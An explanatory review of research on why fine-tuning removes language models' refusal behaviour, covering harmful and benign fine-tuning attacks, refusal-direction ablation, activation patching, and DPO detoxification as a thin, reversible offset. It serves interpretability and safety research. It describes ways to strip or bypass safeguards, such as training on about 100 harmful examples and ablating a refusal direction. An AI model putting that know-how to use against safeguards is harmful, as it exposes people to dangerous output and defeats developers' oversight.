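# Does fine-tuning create new pathways around a language model's safety mechanisms?

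## Refusal, fine-tuning and the tools used to study them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Companies that release these models as chat assistants train them to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones, a behavior researchers call refusal. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small new dataset, can make a model answer nearly every harmful request it used to decline, sometimes with a hundred examples or fewer.

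It is harder to establish what changes inside the model. Fine-tuning might damage the safety mechanism, the internal computation that turns a harmful request into a refusal, or it might leave that mechanism in place and create a new route to compliance around it. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how these models work and of a few measuring tools, all of which have known weaknesses.

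### Where refusal comes from

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus and picks up knowledge of harmful subjects along with general knowledge. The resulting base model refuses very little. In post-training, developers train it first on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then usually on judgements about which of two answers is better (preference optimisation). The post-training data includes examples of declining harmful requests.

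Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave more safety training to two open chat models that their makers had already safety-trained. The models answered 6 to 7% of harmful test prompts before the additional training and none after it, though it used just 256 examples. This training makes a different answer more likely but does not directly delete harmful knowledge.

### How a transformer passes information along

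The models in question are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the architecture in terms that work on refusal still uses. Each token in the prompt starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in a mid-sized model. This running vector is the residual stream. The model then applies a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, and each layer makes two additions to the stream:

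x̃ = x + Attention(x), and then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃).

The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head reads information from the stream at one token and writes it into the stream at another, so the end of a prompt can carry information about its beginning. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which determine the probabilities for the next token.

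Elhage and colleagues point out that what an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A later layer can therefore change the model's answer while leaving the earlier contribution intact. This means the architecture permits the kind of bypass described above, but it isn't evidence that fine-tuning creates one.

Information in the residual stream also tends to lie along directions, which are patterns spread over many entries of the vector rather than confined to one. Researchers looking for refusal usually examine the last positions before the reply begins, because the attention heads there can draw on the whole request and the next token may begin an apology or an answer.

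### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning shows the model prompts and desired responses and adjusts its weights, the numbers in its matrices, to make those responses more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves each original matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction BA, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 trainable numbers, 1/128 as many as W. However, the correction can act along at most 16 independent directions in that matrix. Practitioners often reduce the number of trainable weights further by correcting only some of the matrices, such as those in the attention heads.

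### How easily refusal disappears

Harmful fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of compliance with harmful requests, gives the starkest results. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used rank-16 LoRA to train six open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 such examples each. The models refused 91 to 100% of harmful test prompts before training and 0 to 6% afterwards. The number of examples needed to reduce refusal this much varies by model. Five examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate to 5% or less, while OLMo-2-7B still refused 10 to 18% of prompts after 25.

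Benign fine-tuning, which uses data with no harmful content, can also weaken refusal. When Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, the share of harmful prompts it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. However, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After LoRA training on 100 examples, the MMLU score was almost unchanged and the model answered 2.4% of harmful prompts. With 5,000 examples, it answered 44.8%, while its MMLU score fell by only about three points. Refusal can therefore weaken without a large loss of general ability, but this took far more data.

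Other benign datasets have similar effects. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on school mathematics problems, though less than harmful data causes. The exact size of such losses is somewhat uncertain. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly large swings in safety scores.

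### What the scores measure

There are two common ways to score a response to a harmful prompt. One searches the text for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts a match as a refusal. The other uses a judge, a second language model that labels the response safe or unsafe. Results are usually reported as the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. Guo and colleagues use a judge and divide the number of responses labelled unsafe by the number of prompts. In its experiments, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the phrase-matched refusal rate from one, which takes less computation.

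The subtraction counts every response without a refusal as harmful help. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 responses using both a list of refusal phrases and a judge, and the two methods disagreed on 9,653 (10.6%). In 8,917 of these, the response contained no refusal phrase but the judge rated it safe. For example, when asked for a program to steal data from a company, one fine-tuned model repeated the request and added that it was "highly illegal and unethical". This matched no phrase on the list, but it gave no help with stealing data. The other 736 responses contained a refusal phrase but the judge rated them unsafe, which can happen when a model apologises and then complies.

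A model damaged by training may also produce gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor a helpful answer. Lee and colleagues therefore count a response as a refusal only if its text is reasonably predictable under the original model, which is a rough test of coherence.

The difference matters to the question of new pathways because a fine-tune that only changes how a model words its refusals can get the same phrase-matching score as one that makes the model give working instructions for a crime. Only the second creates a meaningful route to compliance. Some of the experiments with frozen layers depend on this difference.

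In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies of model evaluation and safety and found that attack results depend on the judge, the assumed attacker and the number of attempts allowed. They found no single protocol that developers apply consistently across leading models, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. Careful studies also test harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless.

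### Four tools for looking inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream vector at some layer and predicts "harmful" if the sum passes a threshold. Lee and colleagues fitted probes on 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts and measured the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.946 to 0.976 in safety-trained models, but it was already 0.907 to 0.944 in the corresponding base models, which had no safety training. Most of what the probes detected had therefore come from pretraining. Scores also depend on the choice of prompts. For one popular pairing of harmful and harmless datasets, a classifier that used only the prompts' word frequencies reached 0.992. A good probe score shows that a layer contains information about harmfulness, but not that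 the model uses that information to refuse.

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, as though the network ended there, to show which tokens score highest at that point. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, after noticing that GPT-2's predictions, read this way, move gradually towards the final one. To measure refusal, Guo and colleagues take the highest logit among a set of refusal tokens and subtract the highest among a set of compliance tokens, so a positive margin means that the top refusal token scores higher at that layer. In the original post, nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what the activations contain. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also found the method unreliable on some model families, because layers can represent the same feature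 in different ways. The model may therefore be computing something at layer 15 that leads to refusal even if the lens shows no refusal word there.

Activation patching is an intervention, where the first two tools only observe. The researcher runs the same prompt through two models, say the original and a fine-tuned copy, and overwrites the copy's activations at one layer with the original's. If m is the refusal margin, the effect of the patch is

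(m_patched − m_copy) / (m_original − m_copy),

so 0 means that nothing came across and 1 means that the whole difference did. Swapping the roles of the two models tests whether the fine-tuned state can abolish refusal in the original. Lee and colleagues apply the patch at every step of generation and count actual refusals, and as a control they patch in activations from an unrelated benign prompt, which restores almost nothing.

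Patching results are easy to over-interpret. Patching the full state at the last layer transfers nearly everything the original model computed, so recovery there is almost automatic, and Lee and colleagues use it as the ceiling for their measurements. Recovery at an earlier layer is more informative because it shows that the fine-tuned layers above can still produce a refusal when they receive a clean input. However, the damage is not necessarily at the patched layer and could be anywhere below it.

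Ablation removes something from the model and checks which behaviour goes with it. The best-known case comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged residual-stream activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones and subtracted the second average from the first. This gave a candidate direction for each layer and each of the last few token positions, and they kept the one that worked best on separate validation prompts. Writing r̂ for that direction scaled to length one, ablation replaces every activation x by

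x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x),

which deletes the component of x along r̂ and leaves the rest alone. Across 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, this sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests and brought out unsafe answers. Adding the direction had the reverse effect: a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

Editing the model's weights can make the same deletion permanent, with little effect on most tests of general ability. How well the deletion works depends on the test conditions. On one benchmark, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of prompts without its default system prompt (standing instructions that include safety guidelines) and to 22.6% with it. Arditi and colleagues called the result an existence proof and did not determine what the direction means.

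Later work supports the practical finding but not the idea that refusal has one unique direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to find several directions that control refusal independently, as well as cones in which every direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed clearly, but adding any of them raised refusal in much the same way. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the other kinds.

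*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, October 2026) covers two small open models. In these models, one direction is enough to switch safety refusals on or off, and any of several directions will work. Even five dimensions were too few to control refusal in general, such as obeying an instruction to decline every request. Training data may account for part of the variation. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that teaching a model to open its refusals in varied ways can make ablating a single direction less effective.

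A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts could represent the model's recognition of harm or its decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides evidence that these are distinct. Pushing activations along a harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the models judged the instructions harmful. *HARC* (2026) also finds two separable directions. A probe trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones may therefore be detecting the recognition of harm, so a high score from it is weak evidence about refusal.

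## What the alternative-pathway hypothesis claims and how it can be tested

The idea that fine-tuning builds a route around refusal comes from an experiment by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), reported in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They looked for safety-critical weights in Llama-2 chat models, meaning weights whose removal eliminates refusal but leaves general ability mostly intact. When they froze these weights during fine-tuning, the model usually lost its refusals anyway. Their explanation was that fine-tuning attacks "may introduce new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanisms". They argued that safety-critical weights are sparse, so a new route could easily go around them.

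Wei and colleagues credited the idea to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Lee and colleagues whose 2026 experiments appear above, but the idea only loosely matches that work. Lee, Bai and colleagues studied how safety training stops a small model from writing toxic text, and concluded that the training leaves the toxic capability in place and bypasses it. In their account, the safety training itself is the bypass. They also undid the training by reactivating the old toxic components, which requires no new pathway.

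*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Poppi, Yong and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "alternative pathways hypothesis" and derives two predictions from the hypothesis.

### Three claims in one

The hypothesis combines three claims, and each could be true without the others.

The alternative-pathway hypothesis claims, in part, that the old safety mechanism still works after fine-tuning. Given a harmful request, the fine-tuned model still computes the signal that used to produce a refusal. This is a stronger claim than that the model still recognises harm, which base models also do.

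Another claim is that the model complies because of changes to weights outside its safety mechanism. This claim is only as clear as the definition of which weights make up that mechanism.

The remaining claim, that the changes amount to a new route, is the hardest to pin down. Base models refuse very little, so every safety-trained model already contains some way of answering harmful requests, and fine-tuning might strengthen that instead of building a new one. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) provides a precedent outside safety. It compared a base model with three fine-tuned versions on entity tracking, which means following what a text says about each of several things. The base model's circuit was still present in all three and did the same job, with additional components supporting it.

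Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, reached a similar view by a different method. As a model writes, it stores a key and a value vector for each earlier token in a KV cache, which its attention heads read. Loos and Eberle trained three small chat models on 12 narrow tasks, then had each original model write answers using the fine-tuned model's cache. Habits such as always replying in German mostly transferred, while skills such as extracting structured records mostly did not. Misbehaviour caused by training on bad medical advice transferred in part: Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time with the fine-tuned cache, against 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and 0% for the original. Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA fine-tuning may produce the behaviours that transfer by acting like learned steering, which activates something the original model can already express. None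 of their tasks was the removal of refusal, and the fine-tuned models seemed to depend less on the cache after full fine-tuning or at higher learning rates. But if fine-tuning produces compliance with harmful requests in the same way as it produces replies in German, it does not create a new pathway, even if it bypasses the safety mechanisms.

### Four rival explanations

Fine-tuning may damage the safety mechanism rather than create a pathway around it. A common version of this view, which Guo and colleagues dispute, is that some benign training examples push the weights in directions that conflict with safety, so that learning the new task overwrites the safeguard. They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The model then answered 52.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. With a second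 way of ranking the examples, it answered 66.7%. Conflict seems to make the loss of safety worse, but it is not required for that loss.

This is evidence against one cause of damage to the safety mechanism, but it doesn't rule out others. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes that early updates for an unrelated task may look harmless because they are at right angles to the directions in weight space that safety is sensitive to. Gradient descent does not keep later updates at right angles, so further training can still change the mechanism.

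Safety training may have added only a small correction to a model that otherwise works like its base version. The 2024 study by Lee and colleagues describes this correction as an offset spread over many layers. It also mentions a contrasting result by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on synthetic tasks produced "wrappers" in the late layers. In either case, further fine-tuning would only have to cancel the correction for the base model's behaviour to return, and the model would then comply through a pathway that existed before safety training.

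Almost every example in an ordinary fine-tuning set shows a request followed by an answer. The model may therefore learn a general tendency to comply that is strong enough to outweigh an intact refusal signal. This is the closest rival to the alternative-pathway hypothesis, because in both explanations the original safety mechanism still works and the cause lies elsewhere. The only difference is that, in this one, fine-tuning builds nothing specific to harmful requests.

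The frozen weights may not have been the whole safety mechanism. To isolate safety-critical weights, Wei and colleagues took the weights that mattered most for refusal and excluded those that also mattered for general ability, because removing the top-scoring safety weights without this exclusion cut the model's average accuracy on general tasks from 0.58 to about 0.35. But that result also suggests that refusal depends heavily on shared weights, in which case the list is incomplete. Fine-tuning could then damage refusal through the unlisted weights while the listed ones stayed frozen, and the loss of refusal would look like the effect of a new pathway.

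### A toy model

A model with three adjustable numbers is enough to show how these explanations come apart, and where they don't. Let h be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The model computes a refusal score and a compliance score,

r = 4h and c = 1 + vh,

and refuses if r exceeds c. Before fine-tuning, v is 0. A harmful request gives r = 4 and c = 1, so the model refuses. A harmless one gives r = 0 and c = 1, so it answers.

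Any of three simple changes can make this model answer harmful requests. Raising v from 0 to 5 creates a new route from harm to compliance. Cutting the refusal weight from 4 to 0.5 damages the mechanism. Raising the constant in c from 1 to 5 creates a general tendency to comply. The table gives the scores for a harmful request after each change and the outcomes of three tests, assuming for now that fine-tuning can make only that change.

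| Change | r | c | Freeze the refusal weight beforehand | Restore the refusal weight afterwards | Probe for h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New route (v = 5) | 4 | 6 | Complies | Complies | Perfect |
| Damage (refusal weight = 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | Refuses | Refuses | Perfect |
| General tendency (constant = 5) | 4 | 5 | Complies | Complies | Perfect |

Freezing and restoring can identify damage, but they give the same results for a new route and for a general tendency to comply. Probing for h can't distinguish any of the changes, because none of them affects h. Probing for r can detect the damage, but only if the probe keeps a threshold from the original model, such as 2. After the damage, r is 0.5 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, so a newly fitted probe would still separate them perfectly.

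The compliance score on harmless requests distinguishes a new route from a general tendency to comply, since it stays at 1 with a new route and rises to 5 with a general tendency. On real models, researchers could check refusals unrelated to harm, such as the refusals of incomplete requests that Joad and colleagues studied. A general tendency to comply should weaken these refusals too.

Real training is unlikely to make only one of these changes. On a harmful request, the gap r − c starts at 3. Lowering the refusal weight closes the gap as much as raising v or the constant by the same amount, so gradient descent on harmful examples would move all three at the same rate. Once each has moved by 1, r and c are both 3 and the model complies. If the refusal weight is frozen, the other two close the gap after moving by 1.5 each. Freezing therefore delays the loss of refusal but doesn't prevent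 it, even though lowering the refusal weight accounted for a third of the change in the unfrozen run.

Training on harmless requests changes only the constant, because v and the refusal weight both multiply h, which is 0 for those requests. The constant has to move by 3 before refusal fails. In the toy model, benign fine-tuning can therefore defeat refusal only by increasing the general tendency to comply. Real models don't represent harm as simply 0 or 1, so this is at most a reason to expect that harmful and benign fine-tuning may work differently.

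The amount of training also affects what researchers find when they undo a change. When each of the three numbers has moved by 1, undoing any one change restores refusal, so three research groups could each report having found the cause. When each has moved by 2, r is 2 and c is 5, and undoing only one change does not restore refusal. The mixture of causes is the same in both cases, so an experiment that undoes one change at a single dose (the number of fine-tuning examples) can make that change look like the only cause or like no cause at all.

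If the list of safety-critical weights is incomplete, fine-tuning could remove refusal by changing a weight that the list missed. Suppose the refusal score is r = a × b × h, with a = b = 2 and h = 1. Setting a to 0 abolishes refusal, so a counts as safety-critical. If a is then frozen at 2 and fine-tuning reduces b to 0.25, the score falls from 4 to 0.5 and the model complies, even though no new route exists. Someone who knew only about a would see the same result that prompted the alternative-pathway hypothesis.

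Fine-tuning that cancels a thin safety adjustment can look like either kind of damage. Suppose the base model had a refusal weight of 0.5 and safety training added 3.5. Cutting the weight from 4 to 0.5 removes what safety training added. If fine-tuning instead subtracts 3.5h at a later stage, the weight stays at 4, but the effect added by safety training disappears. Distinguishing cancellation from other damage requires comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model to see whether it has returned to the base model's behavior.

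### Tests on real models

Stitching copies a chosen subset of fine-tuned weights into the original model. Poppi and colleagues built their test on it. They froze the weights they had linked to safety, fine-tuned again, and gave every weight a score:

score = |(fine-tuned value − original value) × gradient of the loss|.

This score estimates how much the change in each weight during fine-tuning affected the model's behaviour on harmful examples. The researchers reasoned that if fine-tuning had created an alternative pathway, the top-scoring weights would not overlap with the frozen ones, and copying the top-scoring weights into the original model would make it give more harmful answers.

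The overlap prediction barely tests the hypothesis, because a frozen weight doesn't move and so scores zero whichever explanation is true. The stitching prediction could fail, so it is a real test. If it succeeds, weights outside the frozen set are enough to produce some harmful compliance. However, it would also succeed if the cause were a general tendency to comply, or a reduced b as in the toy model, where copying the reduced b into the original also abolishes refusal. Poppi and colleagues say their results confirm the hypothesis, but this design can't support a claim that strong.

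Reverting, by contrast, puts original values or settings back into the changed model. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives an example, although it concerns gaining safety rather than losing it. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Full fine-tuning for safety raised the rate of harmless responses to one type of attack from 0.47 to 0.99. Forcing the fine-tuned model to use its original routing lowered the rate to 0.61. Against another attack, fine-tuning raised the rate from 0.10 to 1.00, and the original routing lowered it to 0.54. The paper concludes that the new safety depended on rerouting. Much of it evidently did, but about a quarter of the gain survived in the first case and about half in the second, so rerouting was only part of the explanation. An equivalent test of the alternative-pathway hypothesis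 would revert the changes outside the safety mechanism and measure how much refusal returned.

Stitching tests whether a set of changes is enough to produce a behavior, and reverting tests whether the behavior depends on those changes. Loos and Eberle found that the two tests can give different results. On Llama-3.1-8B, the fine-tuned cache was enough to bring out step-by-step reasoning in the original model, yet the fine-tuned model kept reasoning that way without it. If fine-tuning produces two routes to compliance and either is sufficient, reverting only one won't stop the model from complying, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the reverted route played no part.

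Activation patching has a different weakness. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, note that a module can look critical because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier modules, even if its own weights contribute little to the behaviour. Copying the module's weights while keeping the input fixed tests their contribution more directly. They studied instruction following, but the distinction applies equally to refusal.

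The amount of the model's state that is patched also matters. Guo and colleagues copied the original model's final-layer state into a fine-tuned one and restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. All the explanations predict roughly this result for any last-layer patch, which in the toy model amounts to replacing r and c together. Replacing r alone is far more informative because it restores refusal after damage but has no effect after a new route or a general tendency to comply, since r was already 4 in those cases.

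The table below shows what each explanation predicts for harmful requests. "Listed weights" are the weights researchers have identified as safety-critical. The damage column assumes that all the damage is in these weights, and the cancellation column assumes that the cancelling changes are outside them.

| Test | New pathway | Damage | Cancelled adjustment | General tendency to comply | Incomplete list |
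|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the listed weights, then fine-tune | Refusal lost | Refusal kept, unless training finds another way | Refusal lost | Refusal lost | Refusal lost |
| Probe for the old refusal signal | Present | Weak | Present, then weak after the cancellation | Present | Weak after the altered weights |
| Stitch changes outside the list into the original | Complies; unrelated refusals intact | Refuses | Complies, much like the base model | Complies; unrelated refusals weaken | Complies |
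| Revert changes outside the list | Refuses | Complies | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Patch in only the original refusal signal | Complies | Refuses | Refuses, if patched after the cancellation | Complies | Refuses, if patched after the altered weights |

### What would refute it

The alternative-pathway hypothesis is wrong if any of its three claims is false. The clearest refutation would be evidence that the old refusal signal had collapsed on the harmful requests the fine-tuned model now answers, and that restoring that signal alone made the model refuse again. This would mean the old mechanism was no longer working. If the original model still refused after all the changes outside the mechanism were stitched into it, that would also be strong evidence against the hypothesis, because those changes could not be the cause by themselves. It would also count against the hypothesis if the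 fine-tuned model still complied after the same changes were reverted, though duplicate routes could explain that result.

The route would not be new if the original or base model already had a weaker version of it. In the toy model, v would then start at 0.5 rather than 0. The original model would still refuse, with r = 4 against c = 1.5, and every test in the table would give the same results as for a new route. Only examining the earlier model directly could reveal the difference.

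A failed freeze is much weaker evidence, because four of the five columns predict it and the damage column allows for it. Freezing weights also changes which solutions gradient descent can reach, so the route that appears under a freeze may play little part in ordinary fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues observed a shift in route of this kind in their 2026 experiments. After unrestricted harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, the changes in the upper layers did not abolish refusal by themselves, since the model refused again when those layers received the state from the original model's lower layers. When the lower layers were frozen from the start, fine-tuning abolished refusal by changing the upper layers alone.

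## What safety training changes inside a model

If safety training deletes a model's ability to produce harmful text, fine-tuning has to rebuild that ability. But safety training may only steer the model away from using it, in which case fine-tuning can remove the steering without creating a new pathway.

Researchers study what safety training changes by comparing a model before and after it. The best-known comparison is the 2024 study by Lee and colleagues that Wei and colleagues credited with the alternative-pathway idea. It examined toxic language rather than refusal and used GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers and about 355 million parameters.

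### Finding toxicity in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic from the model's last-layer residual stream, averaged over each comment. They trained it on most of a set of 561,808 labeled comments, and it classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. The probe's weights form a direction in the residual stream, so the researchers next looked for parts of the model that write along it.

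Each MLP block in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons, and its output is a sum of their contributions:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = GELU(kᵢ · x).

The key vector kᵢ determines which states of the residual stream x activate neuron i, and the value vector vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the stream. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers or nearly zero. The researchers selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Under the logit lens, the closest ones promoted swear words, insults and sexual terms.

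Subtracting these vectors during generation made GPT-2's text less toxic. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, the model's continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.453 from Perspective API, an automated rating tool. Subtracting one value vector from the last layer's residual stream lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe direction lowered it to 0.245.

### Direct preference optimisation

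The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. DPO uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a prompt w, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it minimises

loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(y⁺|w) / π_ref(y⁺|w)] − β log[π(y⁻|w) / π_ref(y⁻|w)]).

Here π is the probability the model in training gives a response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the original model, or the rejected response, y⁻, becomes less likely. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the model produce y⁻ less often, without removing its ability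 to produce it.

Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of continuations from Wikipedia sentences. The preferred ones came from GPT-2, and the rejected ones from a version of GPT-2 steered by the toxicity probe. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

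### The learned offset

The weights hardly moved. Every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and this included the toxic key and value vectors. What fell was the activation of the toxic neurons, because the residual stream arriving at them had changed. Lee and colleagues call this change an offset. At a given layer, just before the MLP block, it is

δ = x_DPO − x_GPT2.

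A toxic neuron with key k therefore receives k · x + k · δ instead of k · x. Suppose k · x is 2 for some prompt, which gives an activation of about 1.95. If k · δ is −3, the neuron receives −1 and its activation is about −0.16, so it writes almost nothing toxic. The neuron is the same as before, but the stream no longer enters the region that activates it.

The offset comes from small shifts in many value vectors in earlier MLP blocks. Most of these shifts point in the opposite direction to δ, but they still move the residual stream in the direction of δ because most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and an inactive GELU neuron has a slightly negative activation. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and its value vector changes by −u, the change adds 0.1u to the residual stream. Thousands of these contributions add up to an offset large enough to matter, though no single weight has changed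 much. The researchers conjecture that DPO favours many tiny changes because it discourages the model from drifting far from the original.

The toxic capability was still there. Multiplying the key vectors of the seven neurons whose value vectors best matched the probe by ten raised the toxicity score to 0.458, slightly above that of the original GPT-2, while perplexity stayed at 23.3.

Lee and colleagues describe multiplying a key by ten as enlarging the regions that trigger toxicity. But in their formula, which omits bias terms, this makes the neuron respond about ten times as strongly where k · x is positive, without moving the boundary where k · x is zero. So the edit overpowers the offset rather than removing it, and turning up seven toxic neurons might well make any version of GPT-2 more toxic. The experiment is good evidence that the toxic neurons still work. The close match between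 0.458 and 0.453 means less, since it depends on the choice of seven neurons and a factor of ten.

### Which part is the bypass

In this study, safety training bypasses a toxic capability, whereas under the alternative-pathway hypothesis, fine-tuning bypasses the safety mechanism.

To make the DPO-trained GPT-2 toxic again, a fine-tuning attack would only need to cancel the offset δ by adding something close to −δ to the residual stream before it reached the toxic neurons.

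However, the study doesn't show that fine-tuning attacks work this way, because the reversal was a manual edit to the weights. GPT-2 also doesn't refuse requests. It continues whatever text it receives, so becoming less toxic only means choosing other words, whereas a chat model has to recognise a harmful request and produce a different kind of reply.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

The claim that DPO works by quieting toxic neurons has not held up well. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Andrew Lee, who led the original study, was a co-author.

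In each model as it was before DPO, they set the activations of the 256 neurons best aligned with a toxicity probe to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly through these neurons, this patch should have reproduced most of its effect. The scores come from Detoxify, a different toxicity classifier, so they are not comparable with the ones above.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Before DPO, toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
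|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The arbitrary cut-off of 256 doesn't explain the low figures. In Llama, Yang and colleagues also patched every active, toxic-aligned neuron whose contribution to toxicity had fallen, about 61,000 in all, and the score was still 0.488. In GPT-2, the equivalent patch accounted for about 41% of the effect, so the original explanation fits GPT-2, the model it came from, better than it fits Llama.

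Most of the reduction in toxicity came from elsewhere. Neurons can also lower toxicity by writing more strongly against the toxic direction, and neurons with slightly negative activations contribute too. DPO made between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons write less along the toxic direction, while the rest wrote more along it. Patching all the neurons in the first group lowered Llama's toxicity score to 0.278, about 85% of DPO's effect, and reduced toxicity by more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral. Patching can exceed DPO's effect because it leaves out the neurons that DPO made write more along the toxic direction.

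Yang and colleagues avoided that problem in a further experiment, which used no information from the DPO-trained model. They changed the activations of 55% of Llama's MLP neurons by 1% each, lowering the toxic-aligned ones and raising the others. The toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO, though a measure of text quality worsened somewhat. Very small changes can therefore halve toxicity if they are spread over enough neurons.

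These results weaken the case that the toxic neurons play a central role, but they support the other half of the earlier account, in which safety training adds a small offset spread over many layers. Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions almost anywhere could expose them, though they didn't test such disruptions. If the same is true of refusal, an attacker could undo it at any of a great many places in the model, and freezing a small set of weights would leave nearly all of them unprotected.

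### Wrappers over old capabilities

Experiments in which researchers know exactly what a model could do before fine-tuning give a different picture. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of letters generated by a formal grammar. One task was to count how often a particular letter occurred.

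In the most informative version, the researchers pretrained the models mainly to count the letter a and almost never to count b. They then fine-tuned the models to count b, using strings that always or nearly always contained exactly one more b than a. A model could learn to count b, or it could keep counting a and add one.

The models used the shortcut. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the models counted a's correctly again and got worse at the new task. Linear probes could also still recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper, a small, localised transformation on top of a surviving capability. They often found it in the later half of the network.

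They also tested whether the original capability had survived by retraining the models on the original task. Models whose pretraining had included plenty of examples of the new letter recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the shortcut case, models needed about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model without that earlier training needed 4,500. That difference is too small to settle on its own whether the capability survived.

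A test on models that write simple children's stories gave a clearer result. The researchers fine-tuned the models not to write plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, one of these models and a control whose pretraining data contained no twists both wrote twists in 12% of their stories. After 300 steps, the first model wrote them in 69% of its stories and the control in 44%. Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to refusal by testing how few safety examples restore it.

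Jain and colleagues themselves report limits to the wrapper account. When the learning rate was a tenth of the pretraining rate, rather than a hundredth, fine-tuning sometimes weakened the old capability as well as hiding it. Whether a capability survives therefore depends partly on the learning rate used in fine-tuning.

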